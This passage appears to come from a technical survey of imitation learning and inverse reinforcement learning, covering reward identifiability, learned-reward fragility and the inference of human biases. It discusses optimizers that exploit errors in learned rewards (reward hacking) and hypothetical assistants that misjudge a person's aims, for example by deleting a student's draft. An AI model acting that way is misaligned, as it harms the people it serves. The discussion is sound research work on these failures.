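A clone can also attach an action to the wrong cue, which is called *causal confusion*. Foster and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on it by De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine as one of several reports of instability in cloning. Suppose the person in the park always slows down at bends, and every bend happens to have a lamppost. A clone that slows down for lampposts would fit the recordings perfectly, but it would also slow down on a straight path with lampposts and go too fast at a bend without one. Something similar may have happened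 in the block-pushing tasks, where training one network on several tasks sometimes made it worse at handling new colors. Toyer and colleagues suspect that the network was using color to tell which task it was doing.

Inferring a reward doesn't automatically remove this problem. If the reward's features include lampposts, IRL could infer a reward for moving slowly near them. Practice in the same park wouldn't correct the mistake, since bends and lampposts would still occur together, but a recording made on a different path might.

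Most of these failures would do limited harm in a robot that pushes blocks, but the same fixed arc could do much more harm in a car. A clone can also perform a routine competently in a situation where that routine is wrong.

### Searching for a way back

A more recent system combines practice, a learned reward and planning. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, start with a diffusion policy cloned from demonstrations. They let it practice and use the results, together with the demonstrations, to train a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of actions, and a reward model, which scores how much a predicted situation resembles the demonstrator's. Their system, SAILOR, then chooses each action as follows:

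1. The cloned policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. The world model simulates 256 altered versions of this plan. The reward model scores the simulated situations, and another network estimates how well things would go afterwards.
3. SAILOR concentrates its search around the better alterations and repeats the simulation several times.
4. It carries out the first action of the corrected plan and starts again from the new situation.

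Some of the results of this search also go back into training the cloned policy, so that it needs less correction later.

The test covered 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as stacking blocks, opening a door and using a tool. Jain and colleagues ran each trained system 50 times and repeated the training with three random seeds. In all 12 tasks, SAILOR succeeded more often than the diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. When the diffusion policy was given 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations on some of the tasks, it improved at first but leveled off after about 100 and still trailed SAILOR at 200. Diffusion policies are the kind that resisted the exponential case relatively well, but recovery was still needed in these tasks.

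The researchers also let the cloned policy fail, reset the robot to a point where it could still succeed, and had SAILOR take over. SAILOR finished the task in the examples they show. The reward model gave low scores to subtle failures, such as picking up a tool properly but narrowly missing the place to hang it.

An IRL method that learned a reward and practiced, but had no world model, didn't match SAILOR even with five times as much practice.

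| System | Practice | Learned reward | World model and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | no | no | no |
| IRL without a world model | yes | yes | no |
| SAILOR | yes | yes | yes |

The last two rows differ mainly in the world model and the search it allows, so those probably account for most of the reduction in practice needed. The reward's contribution is harder to judge because every system in the comparison that practiced had one. A clone that a person corrected during practice, as in DAgger, would have been a natural addition, but Jain and colleagues deliberately avoid such corrections to save the person's time. Wu and Choudhury's test with shaky hands also lacked this comparison.

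SAILOR's reward model was also easier to learn than a model of what a person wants. It learned to tell the demonstrator's situations from the robot's own failures in the same task, much as GAIL's discriminator does, and the engineers kept updating it as the robot improved. Searching against a learned score can backfire if the search finds plans that score well for the wrong reasons. Jain and colleagues checked for this by simulating up to eight times as many alterations as in training, and performance didn't drop. They also subtracted a penalty when their estimates of what happens later disagreed, which applies some of the caution that the third view recommends.

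SAILOR's developers expect its world model to be accurate only near situations that the demonstrator or the robot has visited. The tests used the same tasks the robot had practiced, so they show that SAILOR can recover from its own mistakes, but they don't show what it would do in a rearranged room. To succeed there, the robot would need a world model that is accurate in the new room and a reward that still identifies the right result.

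Language models make it possible to separate these two needs, because the dynamics of text don't have to be learned; each new token is added to the end of the existing text. A reward model can therefore choose among several complete answers without a world model. Jain and colleagues argue that cloning was insufficient even here, since developers trained models to predict text from the whole internet and still needed reinforcement learning from human feedback to make them robust. But this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of inferring a reward, because human feedback also adds new information, namely people's judgments of the model's own answers. To isolate that benefit, developers would have to train both systems on the same demonstrations and give the clone the same amount of practice.

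## What demonstrations leave open about the reward

Even with unlimited practice and a perfect model of the park, a robot still needs a reward that is correct for the lawn and the flower beds. No number of recordings of a person on the path can guarantee one. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out that if someone walks from A to B, liking B and disliking A explain the trip equally well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless because the competing rewards lead to the same behavior, but the rest matters most in states the demonstrations don't cover.

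### Rewards that fit every walk

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a demonstrated policy optimal. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and let $R$ list the reward of every state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the person acts according to their policy, and $P_a$ the matrix when they take action $a$ everywhere instead. The policy is optimal if, for every action $a$, every entry of this list is at least zero:

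$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state under the person's policy. Multiplying those values by $P_\pi$ gives the average value of the next state after the person's own action, and multiplying by $P_a$ gives the average after action $a$. The condition therefore requires the next state to be at least as valuable, on average, after the person's action as after any other.

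A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every state then has a value of zero and no action is better than another. Walking to the kiosk is optimal under this reward, and so is circling a tree all day.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write the same kind of condition for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Each inequality rules out half of the space of possible weights, but setting every weight to zero always satisfies them all. Shehab and colleagues describe a common way to choose among the remaining rewards, which is to take the one that makes the person's actions beat the next-best alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward only because the designers prefer a wide margin, since the recordings fit the zero reward just as well.

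The condition also assumes that we know the person's action in every state. Lazzati and Metelli's feasible set requires the person's actions to be optimal only in the states the person reaches, so if the person walked only on the path, it places no requirement on actions on the lawn.

### Changing the reward without changing the best policy

Ng and colleagues described one harmless kind of ambiguity, *potential shaping*, in 1999. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

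$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The robot gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount, equally discounted, when it leaves. Over a long run, these gains and losses cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state. The robot's actions can't affect that term, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose that the original reward gives points only for reaching the kiosk, that there is no discounting, and that a state's potential is minus its distance from the kiosk in steps. The shaped reward also adds 1 for every step toward the kiosk and subtracts 1 for every step away from it. A detour adds nothing to the total, because each extra step toward the kiosk only makes up for a step away, even though the shaped reward seems to describe someone who enjoys getting closer. A robot with either reward takes the same route, even after a slip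 onto the grass.

This also holds in a new environment, provided the bonus depends on where the robot actually ends up. IRL often learns a reward for a state and an action, $r(s,a)$, and this reward has the old environment's transition probabilities built into it. A shaped $r(s,a)$ would give 1 for the command "forward" because forward used to bring the robot closer to the kiosk. If someone then reversed the wheels, the robot would still get 1 for "forward" while driving away. After Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls, their agent replayed recorded actions in much the same way.

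### What the person's whole policy reveals

People's choices vary, and the variation carries information. If a person takes the short branch 70% of the time under a Boltzmann-type model, the percentage shows how much better the short branch is for them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much we could learn from knowing all of these percentages exactly. In the soft-optimal model, which they used, every reward that fits has the form

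$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')],$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives a reward that produces exactly the same policy, and $v(s)$ is then the value of state $s$ under that reward.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 1,000 positions and 5 actions, the reward consists of 5,000 numbers. The person's policy supplies only 4,000 independent ones, because the five probabilities at each position must sum to 1. That leaves 1,000 numbers free, one for each position. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that ordinary Boltzmann rationality leaves the same freedom.

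The fork in the path illustrates what this freedom means. Take $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and compare two choices of $v$.

| | $v=0$ everywhere | $v=5$ at the start of the long branch, 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for entering the short branch | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Reward for entering the long branch | −1.20 | −5.70 |
| Bonus on the next step, at the start of the long branch | 0 | 5 |

With $v=0$, the person mildly prefers to turn onto the short branch. With $v=5$, they strongly dislike turning onto the long branch but enjoy the view once there. Under both rewards, they take the short branch 70% of the time, because the choice depends only on the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted future value.

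All of this assumes that we know $\pi(a\mid s)$. On the lawn we don't, because the person never went there, so we can't use the formula to calculate a reward. Whatever reward we assign to the lawn, some policy there would satisfy the formula. Cao and colleagues make the same point about states that the demonstrator can't reach, where observers learn nothing about the person's actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. Even in that setting, the demonstrator's behavior in one fixed environment can't rule out potential shaping or any change to the reward in situations that the demonstrator has zero probability of encountering.

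### Two robots beside a flower bed

Demonstrations leave the reward in unvisited states undetermined, which could send a robot across a flower bed that its owner wanted to protect. Potential shaping wouldn't do this. Suppose that the person in the park acts optimally, always takes the short branch, and has no quicker route to the kiosk than the path. The *time-only* reward gives −1 per step until the robot reaches the kiosk. The *flower-sparing* reward is the same, except that it subtracts 3 more for each step on a flower bed.

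Both rewards explain every recorded walk. The path is the quickest route, so it is optimal when only time matters. Adding a penalty for crossing flower beds, even one of 3 million, makes other routes worse but doesn't change the path's reward, so the path stays optimal.

Now a dog pushes the robot off the path to the far side of a flower bed. The robot can drive straight across the bed or go around it.

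| Route to the kiosk | Steps | Steps on flowers | Time-only value | Flower-sparing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the bed | 10 | 4 | −10 | −22 |
| Round the bed | 14 | 0 | −14 | −14 |

The robot with the time-only reward crosses the flower bed and the one with the flower-sparing reward goes around it, even though both have the same recordings, an accurate model of the park and a perfect planner. The designers can make the robot cautious where the two rewards lead to different routes, but neither caution nor more recordings of the same walk would reveal which reward is right.

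In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhou and Li address this gap between fitting the data and getting the task right. They call a reward aligned with a task if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one. The time-only reward fits the recordings perfectly but is not aligned once pushes are possible, because a policy that tramples flowers can then earn more than one that spares them. Zhou and Li also prove that learning from only a few representative trajectories can, with high probability, produce a policy that performs far worse than the best one under the true reward.

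Skalse and colleagues show that recordings of a person acting optimally place almost no limit on the reward in states the person never visited, except that leaving the path can't lead to more total reward than staying on it. The lawn could even have a high reward, if stepping onto it carries a penalty large enough to cancel the benefit.

If the person is Boltzmann-rational, staying off the flowers is more informative. Suppose that $\beta=1$ and that stepping onto a bed beside the path and back again takes two extra steps. If only time mattered, the person would step onto the bed about 12% of the times they passed it, and the chance that they would stay off it 100 times in a row would be about 3 in a million. Under the flower-sparing reward, they would step onto the bed less than 1% of the time, and the chance of the same record would be about 50%. The recordings would then be strong evidence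 for the flower-sparing reward. But this conclusion depends on a model in which people make pointless detours 12% of the time, and someone who keeps to paths out of habit would leave the same recordings.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether ambiguity matters. A source of data is good enough for a use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result in that use. They apply the test to many combinations of data and uses, assuming unlimited data and a person who follows the assumed choice model exactly. Applied to the park, their results for computing the best policy are as follows.

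| Unlimited recordings of | Starting at the gate, same park | After a push onto the lawn, same park | Park where actions have new effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimal person who sometimes takes each equally good route | harmless | can matter | can matter |
| A Boltzmann-rational person | harmless | harmless | can matter |

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if the robot starts at the gate and only has to do what the person did, but a good clone could do that too. The optimal person never visits the lawn, so the recordings can't determine what the robot should do there. A Boltzmann-rational person gives every action some probability, so unlimited recordings would eventually cover the whole lawn. Real recordings are finite, so a designer who relies on the Boltzmann model still has no data for some of the lawn.

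When the dynamics change, an inferred reward can be wrong even in states the demonstrations covered. Suppose a step forward on dry pavement succeeds 90% of the time and slips sideways 10% of the time. The person's behavior reveals only the average reward of the step. A reward of 1 for either outcome has an average of 1, but so does a reward of 0 for success and 10 for slipping. On ice, where half of all steps slip, the averages would be 1 and 5, so a robot with the second reward would seek out ice. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics have changed, the average learned reward in the new environment could take any value. This result requires a reward that can depend on the next state. Designers can avoid it by leaving the next state out of the reward, although potential shaping can still cause problems, as it did with the reversed wheels.

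### Errors that the optimizer finds

In practice, a learning algorithm returns one of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations. If that reward is a neural network, its scores on the lawn can be as arbitrary as a clone's actions there. But a robot that optimizes the reward searches for the highest score, which may be high only because of an error.

Suppose 1,000 patches of lawn all have a reward of 0, and a network estimates those rewards with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A robot wandering across the lawn at random would encounter errors that average about 0. A planner that could reach every patch would choose the one with the largest positive error, typically about +3.2. If each step on the path earns 2, the planner would leave the path to sit on that patch. Averaging five independent networks would reduce the largest error to about 1.4,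 and the planner would stay on the path.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found something similar in experiments. They trained rewards on comparisons between short clips of behavior rather than on demonstrations, and a program answered each comparison using a known true reward. One policy, the *sampler*, learned alongside the reward and supplied the clips. They then froze the reward and used it to train a new policy, the *relearner*, from scratch. If the reward had described the task correctly, the relearner should have done about as well as the sampler.

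One test environment had two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the agent's true reward came from staying in the inside room. The sampler usually stayed there, so the comparisons included little data from the outside room, and single networks assigned falsely high rewards to some locations in it. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so testing only the samplers, which learned alongside the reward, would have missed the problem. The network received each location as a separate label that didn't show which locations were close together, so it had little basis for extrapolating. A network that takes images as input might do better.

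McKinney and colleagues also used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and varied how long the sampler trained while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. With more training, the samplers ran better but the relearners did worse. When the sampler trained longest, for 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running. They suspect that the reward learned from these clips was a poor guide for a new policy, which starts by moving badly. They didn't find a significant effect of this kind in the simpler room environments.

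Recordings of a competent person are even more one-sided than those clips, so there is reason to expect the same weakness in IRL. The evidence is indirect, though. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier IRL work in which policies retrained on a learned reward matched the expert's performance, and their own tests used simple environments.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested whether a different kind of reward has the same weakness. Its method uses human feedback to correct a flawed reward. New policies trained from scratch on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair. The researchers recommend training new policies for the same number of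 steps as the policy used during the repair, which would be hard to guarantee for a robot that keeps planning after deployment.

*SR-Reward* (2025) learns directly from demonstrations and gives high rewards to states and actions that the expert visited often. To keep the reward low elsewhere, its developers trained the network to give lower scores to slightly altered versions of the expert's trajectories. They expect this to work only near the demonstrations, with large errors farther away, so they focused their experiments on learning from fixed datasets. In the park, the method might correctly score a wheel just over the edge of the path, but its score for the middle of the lawn would still be a guess. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this as an open weakness of IRL-style rewards, so its reward model for robot manipulation includes a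 separate check meant to keep the reward reliable when the robot sees something unfamiliar.

### Ruling out some of the rewards

Designers can assume that the reward depends only on where the person is, not on what they do there. This usually rules out potential shaping, which adds a term that depends on where each action leads. Shaping remains possible only if all the actions available in each state lead to the same average potential. For example, if a piece on a checkerboard has to move to a neighboring square every turn, every move from a black square leads to a white one and vice versa, so black and white squares could have different potentials without affecting any choice. If the piece can also stay where it is, this no longer works, because staying and moving lead to different potentials.

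Cao and colleagues prove that when each action has only one possible outcome, a state-only reward is fixed up to an added constant, unless the states can be divided in a similar way. The proof again needs the person's full policy in every state. The assumption that the reward depends only on the state may also be false. For example, a person may not mind where they are on the path but care a lot about whether they run or walk past a small child.

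Preferring simple rewards also narrows the choice. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time and give an algorithm that finds the reward with the fewest changes. They also look for rewards that use as few features as possible. In the park, however, preferring fewer features would favor the time-only reward, because a flower penalty would not help explain anything in the recordings.

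Recordings from a second environment provide evidence about the reward. At the fork, either reward could explain the choices of a person with a discount factor of 0.9, but also observing a less patient person with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5 would show which one is right. If both people mildly prefer the short branch, the less patient person still takes the long branch 30% of the time. If they dislike the turn but enjoy the view that follows, the less patient person takes the long branch only about 5% of the time, because the view counts for less.

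Cao and colleagues prove this in general. Two environments, which may differ in their discount factors or in the effects of actions, give two versions of the formula with the same $r$ but different functions $v$ and $\tilde v$. Subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde v(s')]-v(s)+\tilde v(s).$$

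The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. With 1,000 positions and 5 actions, there are 5,000 equations in 2,000 unknowns. If the environments differ enough that the equations determine $v$ or $\tilde v$ up to a constant, the equations also determine the reward up to a constant. If the environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

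A deadline can also help identify the reward within a single environment. On the last step, the person's choice depends only on the immediate reward and any known reward for where they finish. Earlier choices then show how much they value the future. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward doesn't change over time, these choices identify it up to a constant, provided the person can reach every state and the available routes are varied enough.

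### Choosing where the person demonstrates

The park's managers could settle the question about the flowers by closing the path beside a bed. Two well-chosen closures can put limits on the penalty for stepping on flowers, which any number of ordinary walks would leave open. Suppose the first closure lets the person either cross the bed in 10 steps, 4 of them on flowers, or go round it in 14. If the person goes round, the time-only reward no longer fits, and the extra penalty for each step on flowers must be at least 1. Suppose the managers then block the short way round, so that avoiding the bed takes 60 steps more than crossing it. If the person now crosses, the extra penalty for each step on flowers is at most 15.

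*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of choice. In each round, the method picks an environment from a list and receives a few demonstrations there. The environments have the same states and actions but different dynamics, such as different weights and friction for the objects a robot handles. The method assumes that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known $\beta$ and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

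The method first goes through all the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then looks for environments where the best policy depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. If changing some part of the reward wouldn't change the person's behavior in an environment, demonstrations there can't reveal that part. The method therefore skips environments where demonstrations would mostly repeat information it already has.

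Villin and colleagues prove that after $n$ rounds, the learned reward's largest shortfall across the environments on the list falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments on the list, but their bound on the length of the opening phase grows with it. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. Its rewards also transferred best to environments that weren't on the list.

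Larian and colleagues study a teacher who knows the intended reward and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible. The feedback can include demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, corrections, and emergency stops when the robot does something wrong. The method first picks environments that rule out different sets of rewards, then picks feedback within them that takes little effort to give. In environments not used for teaching, it led to much lower regret than spreading feedback evenly did for the same total effort.

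They also compared the kinds of feedback within a single environment. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most rewards, because each one implies that the person's actions were better than many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most. Comparisons can cover places where the person never walked, so a designer could ask whether the person would prefer a robot that crosses the flower bed or one that goes round it. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of behavior would determine the reward of every move possible in that environment. The noise is necessary because how often people contradict themselves shows how close two options are in value. McKinney and colleagues' experiments suggest a practical limit, because comparisons drawn only from where a policy usually goes can leave the reward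 in the outside room just as uncertain as demonstrations would.

Villin and colleagues' guarantee includes an extra error for environments that weren't on the list, and more demonstrations in the listed environments can't remove it. If none of the park closures sends the person near the pond, the robot's reward for driving into the pond is still a guess.

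## Whether human departures from the goal are mistakes

Designers can learn what the person in the park wants by closing paths and adding new environments, but only if they know how the person's wants turn into choices. People also make mistakes, forget things, put things off and act on habit. A robot that could separate these lapses from the person's real aims could achieve those aims better than the person does. If it confused the two, it could discard something the person cared about or pursue something the person did by accident.

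### What happens to the 30%

Under Boltzmann rationality, the person's 70/30 split between the short and long branches at the fork implies a difference in value of

$$Q_{\text{short}}-Q_{\text{long}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx\frac{0.85}{\beta}.$$

The correction comes from optimizing the reward, not from inferring the gap in value between the branches. An optimizer always takes the branch with the higher value, however small the gap, so the robot would take the short branch every time even if the person had taken it only 51% of the time. If the robot instead chooses at random by the Boltzmann formula with the same $\beta$, it takes the long branch on 30% of its walks, just as a clone would.

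If the reward can be set separately for each state and action, the best action under the fitted reward is always the person's most common one. In the same park, the designers could therefore get the same correction from a clone that always takes its most probable action. IRL can do more when the reward depends on only a few features, because hundreds of other choices can then outweigh a bad habit at one fork.

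The correction helps if the person took the long branch absent-mindedly. But suppose the person takes it on icy mornings, which are 30% of days, because the short branch slopes toward the pond. The long branch adds 3 steps, and using the short branch on ice adds 20 on average. The recordings include positions and directions but no weather.

| Walker | Average cost per walk, in steps |
|---|---|
| The person, who can see the ice | 0.9 |
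| A clone that takes the long branch on a random 30% of walks | 5.1 |
| An optimizer that always takes the short branch | 6.0 |
| A robot that always takes the long branch | 3.0 |

A robot that optimizes the fitted reward never takes the long branch, so it loses the precaution against ice. The clone still takes the long branch on some days, but most of them are the wrong days, so it keeps little of the protection. A robot that can't see ice would do best to take the long branch every day.

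If the robot has a camera that shows the ice, a clone trained on the images could learn when to take the long branch. A planner would still take the short one if its reward covered only distance and grass and its transition model left out ice. Steinhardt and Evans describe this risk in a 2017 post on misspecification. A person who has more information than we assume may follow a good plan that looks irrational to us. A person may also have less information than we assume. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a model that assumes full knowledge would infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink.

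### Alice's nine days

Steinhardt and Evans also show how a machine could mistake procrastination for lack of interest. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or relax, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$ for finishing, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The machine is given the utility of working and has to infer $R$ from her choices.

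People often leave a task they care about until the last minute, whereas a fully rational person would either do it on the first day or never do it. One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a short delay makes effort or a reward feel much smaller, but the same delay further in the future makes little difference. Suppose Alice has nine days to do a day's work. The work feels half as unpleasant if it is a day away, and the reward arrives on the same date whenever she does it. Every morning, working tomorrow looks better than working today, so she puts it off until the ninth day, when she can't wait any longer.

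Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to this behavior. The first treats Alice as optimal apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise (the randomness in the Boltzmann formula). After six days of delay, this model gives a very high probability that $R$ is too small to justify the work, meaning Alice doesn't care about the task. In the second model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, that probability never becomes high. When Alice finishes on the last day, the first model's estimate of $R$ returns almost to its starting point, because noise now accounts for all nine days in that model.

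An assistant that relied on the first model might clear the paper from Alice's calendar on day six. The second model avoids this only because its designers thought of the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misjudges the work and misses the deadline. A machine that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

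Shah explained the general problem in an interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP. The Boltzmann model treats each mistake as an independent random event, so making the same mistake every time would be very improbable. At $\beta=1$, the chance of picking the worse of two options ten times in a row, when their values differ by 1, is about 2 in a million. Under the model, it is more likely that the person wanted that option. A robot that optimizes the fitted reward would therefore avoid the person's occasional mistakes but repeat their regular ones.

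Inattention can lead IRL to infer the wrong reward in a similar way. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* simulated people with limited attention moving among cones, parked cars and patches of ice. The paper tested how well IRL could explain their behavior while assuming full attention, with a bonus or penalty for crossing ice allowed in the inferred reward. If a person crosses ice because they haven't noticed it, a bonus could make the crossing look deliberate, and a planner with that reward would seek out ice.

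### Why better prediction doesn't identify mistakes

Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that the usual way of improving a model of behavior, making its predictions more accurate, won't identify mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of a person also predicts the person's mistakes, so a machine that follows it will repeat them. To do better than the person, the machine needs information about which parts of the behavior to discard. In IRL, that information comes from the *error model*, the part of the choice model that describes how people fall short of their goals. Christiano considers the error model "the main affair" because it separates IRL from mimicry.

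Christiano isolates the difficulty in what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. We have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we have to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. The table would cover the lawn, the flower beds and every icy morning, so the gaps in the recordings would no longer matter. But it would list only actions, without showing which ones were mistakes. He thinks the problem is wide open, and still very hard if we limit it to simple decisions in a toy world.

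Scoring models on accuracy can even favor the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but a small error in another part of the model could bring its accuracy below 99%. They acknowledge that finer details might reveal the goal, for instance if the person did the work in a way that only made sense as preparation. But they warn that a model with the right mechanism doesn't always predict better. For years, models that treated text as a simple chain of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure.

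Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. In those tasks people make many more kinds of mistakes, and a machine that only matched human experts would be less useful.

### Any goal can explain any behavior

Mindermann and Armstrong proved a stronger version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is their reward function and the *planner* $p$ is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. Even if we know the person's policy $\pi$ exactly, we still have to find a planner and a reward for which $p(R)=\pi$.

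They prove that for every policy and every reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. The walk to the kiosk therefore has many explanations, including these:

| Planner | Reward | Explanation of the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, always picks the best action | $R$, for reaching the kiosk | The person wants to reach the kiosk and succeeds. |
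| Anti-rational, always picks the worst action | $-R$, for staying away from the kiosk | The person wants to avoid the kiosk and gets every step wrong. |
| Indifferent, walks the same way whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The person wants nothing and walks there anyway. |

All three explanations predict every step of the walk. A robot that optimized the inferred reward would go to the kiosk under the first explanation and avoid it under the second. Under the third, it would have no reason to do anything. New environments can reduce the ambiguity about the reward when the choice model is known. Here they may not help, because $R$ with a rational planner and $-R$ with an anti-rational one predict the same behavior in every environment. Mindermann and Armstrong also show that, without assumptions about the planner, there is always a reward that fits the behavior and under which the robot's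 regret is at least half the maximum possible.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. For any pair that fits the person, applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The indifferent pair's program needs only $\pi$ and a few extra instructions, so it is nearly as short as possible. Changing $(p,R)$ into its anti-rational counterpart takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward from its opposite.

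Another very short planner-reward pair combines a planner that uses only immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. In the states an optimal person visits, Lazzati and Metelli got the same reward by averaging over the feasible set, and planning with it mostly gave the same results as imitation.

The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe each bias in detail. In *anchoring*, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much that person will pay for something. A full account would have to say how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong leave the claim about length as a conjecture, since nobody can write out the reasonable explanation and measure it. Their result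 also assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation had the shortest program, but only if they already knew that explanation.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that IRL needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Behavior alone can't supply these assumptions. They point out that people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions.

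*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) tested how people make these judgments. In one experiment, 20 people watched an animated figure try to collect one of three gems in a maze with locked doors. On its way to the red gem, the figure used a key on the first door without collecting two other keys, and got stuck at the second door. As soon as it opened the first door, the viewers recognized that it wanted the red gem. A Boltzmann model's estimate of the goal instead shifted toward the yellow gem, the only one the figure could still reach without a key.

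In another experiment, a figure trying to spell "pear" with blocks stacked them as "paer". People still guessed "pear", while the Boltzmann model favored "reap" because that word took fewer moves to complete. A model that allowed for poor planning, slips and confused goals matched people's guesses best overall. The researchers had designed the animations around those kinds of mistakes, so the result shows that people assume others make such mistakes, but not that the list is complete.

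### Learning the mistakes from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's biases with only weak assumptions. In one version, the designers know the person's reward in some tasks. The network learns from those tasks how the person plans, then uses this to infer the reward in the others. In the other version, the designers assume that the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the reward together to fit the person's behavior. In both versions, the designers assume that the person plans the same way across similar tasks.

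The demonstrators were simulated agents on small grids. Some planned optimally, and others were shortsighted, overconfident or underconfident, or discounted future rewards hyperbolically. Each type also had a noisier version. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally with its inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
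|---|---|
| Assume that the demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the biases, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learn the biases, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learn the biases without either assumption | 3% |

The last row shows Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem in practice. The network could still fit a planner and a reward to the behavior, but optimizing that reward earned almost nothing.

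All five methods used a neural network that plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose to 98%, compared with 86 to 89% for the methods that learned biases. The exact planner also scored 96 to 97% on hyperbolic discounters without added noise, even though it did not model their bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that approximate planning lowers the score more than learning the biases raises it. Their full results are more favorable to learning the biases, because the exact planner averaged only 72% over all the demonstrators and must have done badly on some of the others.

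*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes leaving out the planner and training a model to infer reward directly from behavior, using tasks where the reward is known. This avoids having to describe people's biases, but the link between behavior and reward still has to be similar in the new tasks.

Real people's rewards are hard to know. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets are exactly twice as good as one for anyone who maximizes expected utility. That would give designers a scale, but it assumes people are rational about probabilities, which the method would also need to test.

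### When the person is still learning

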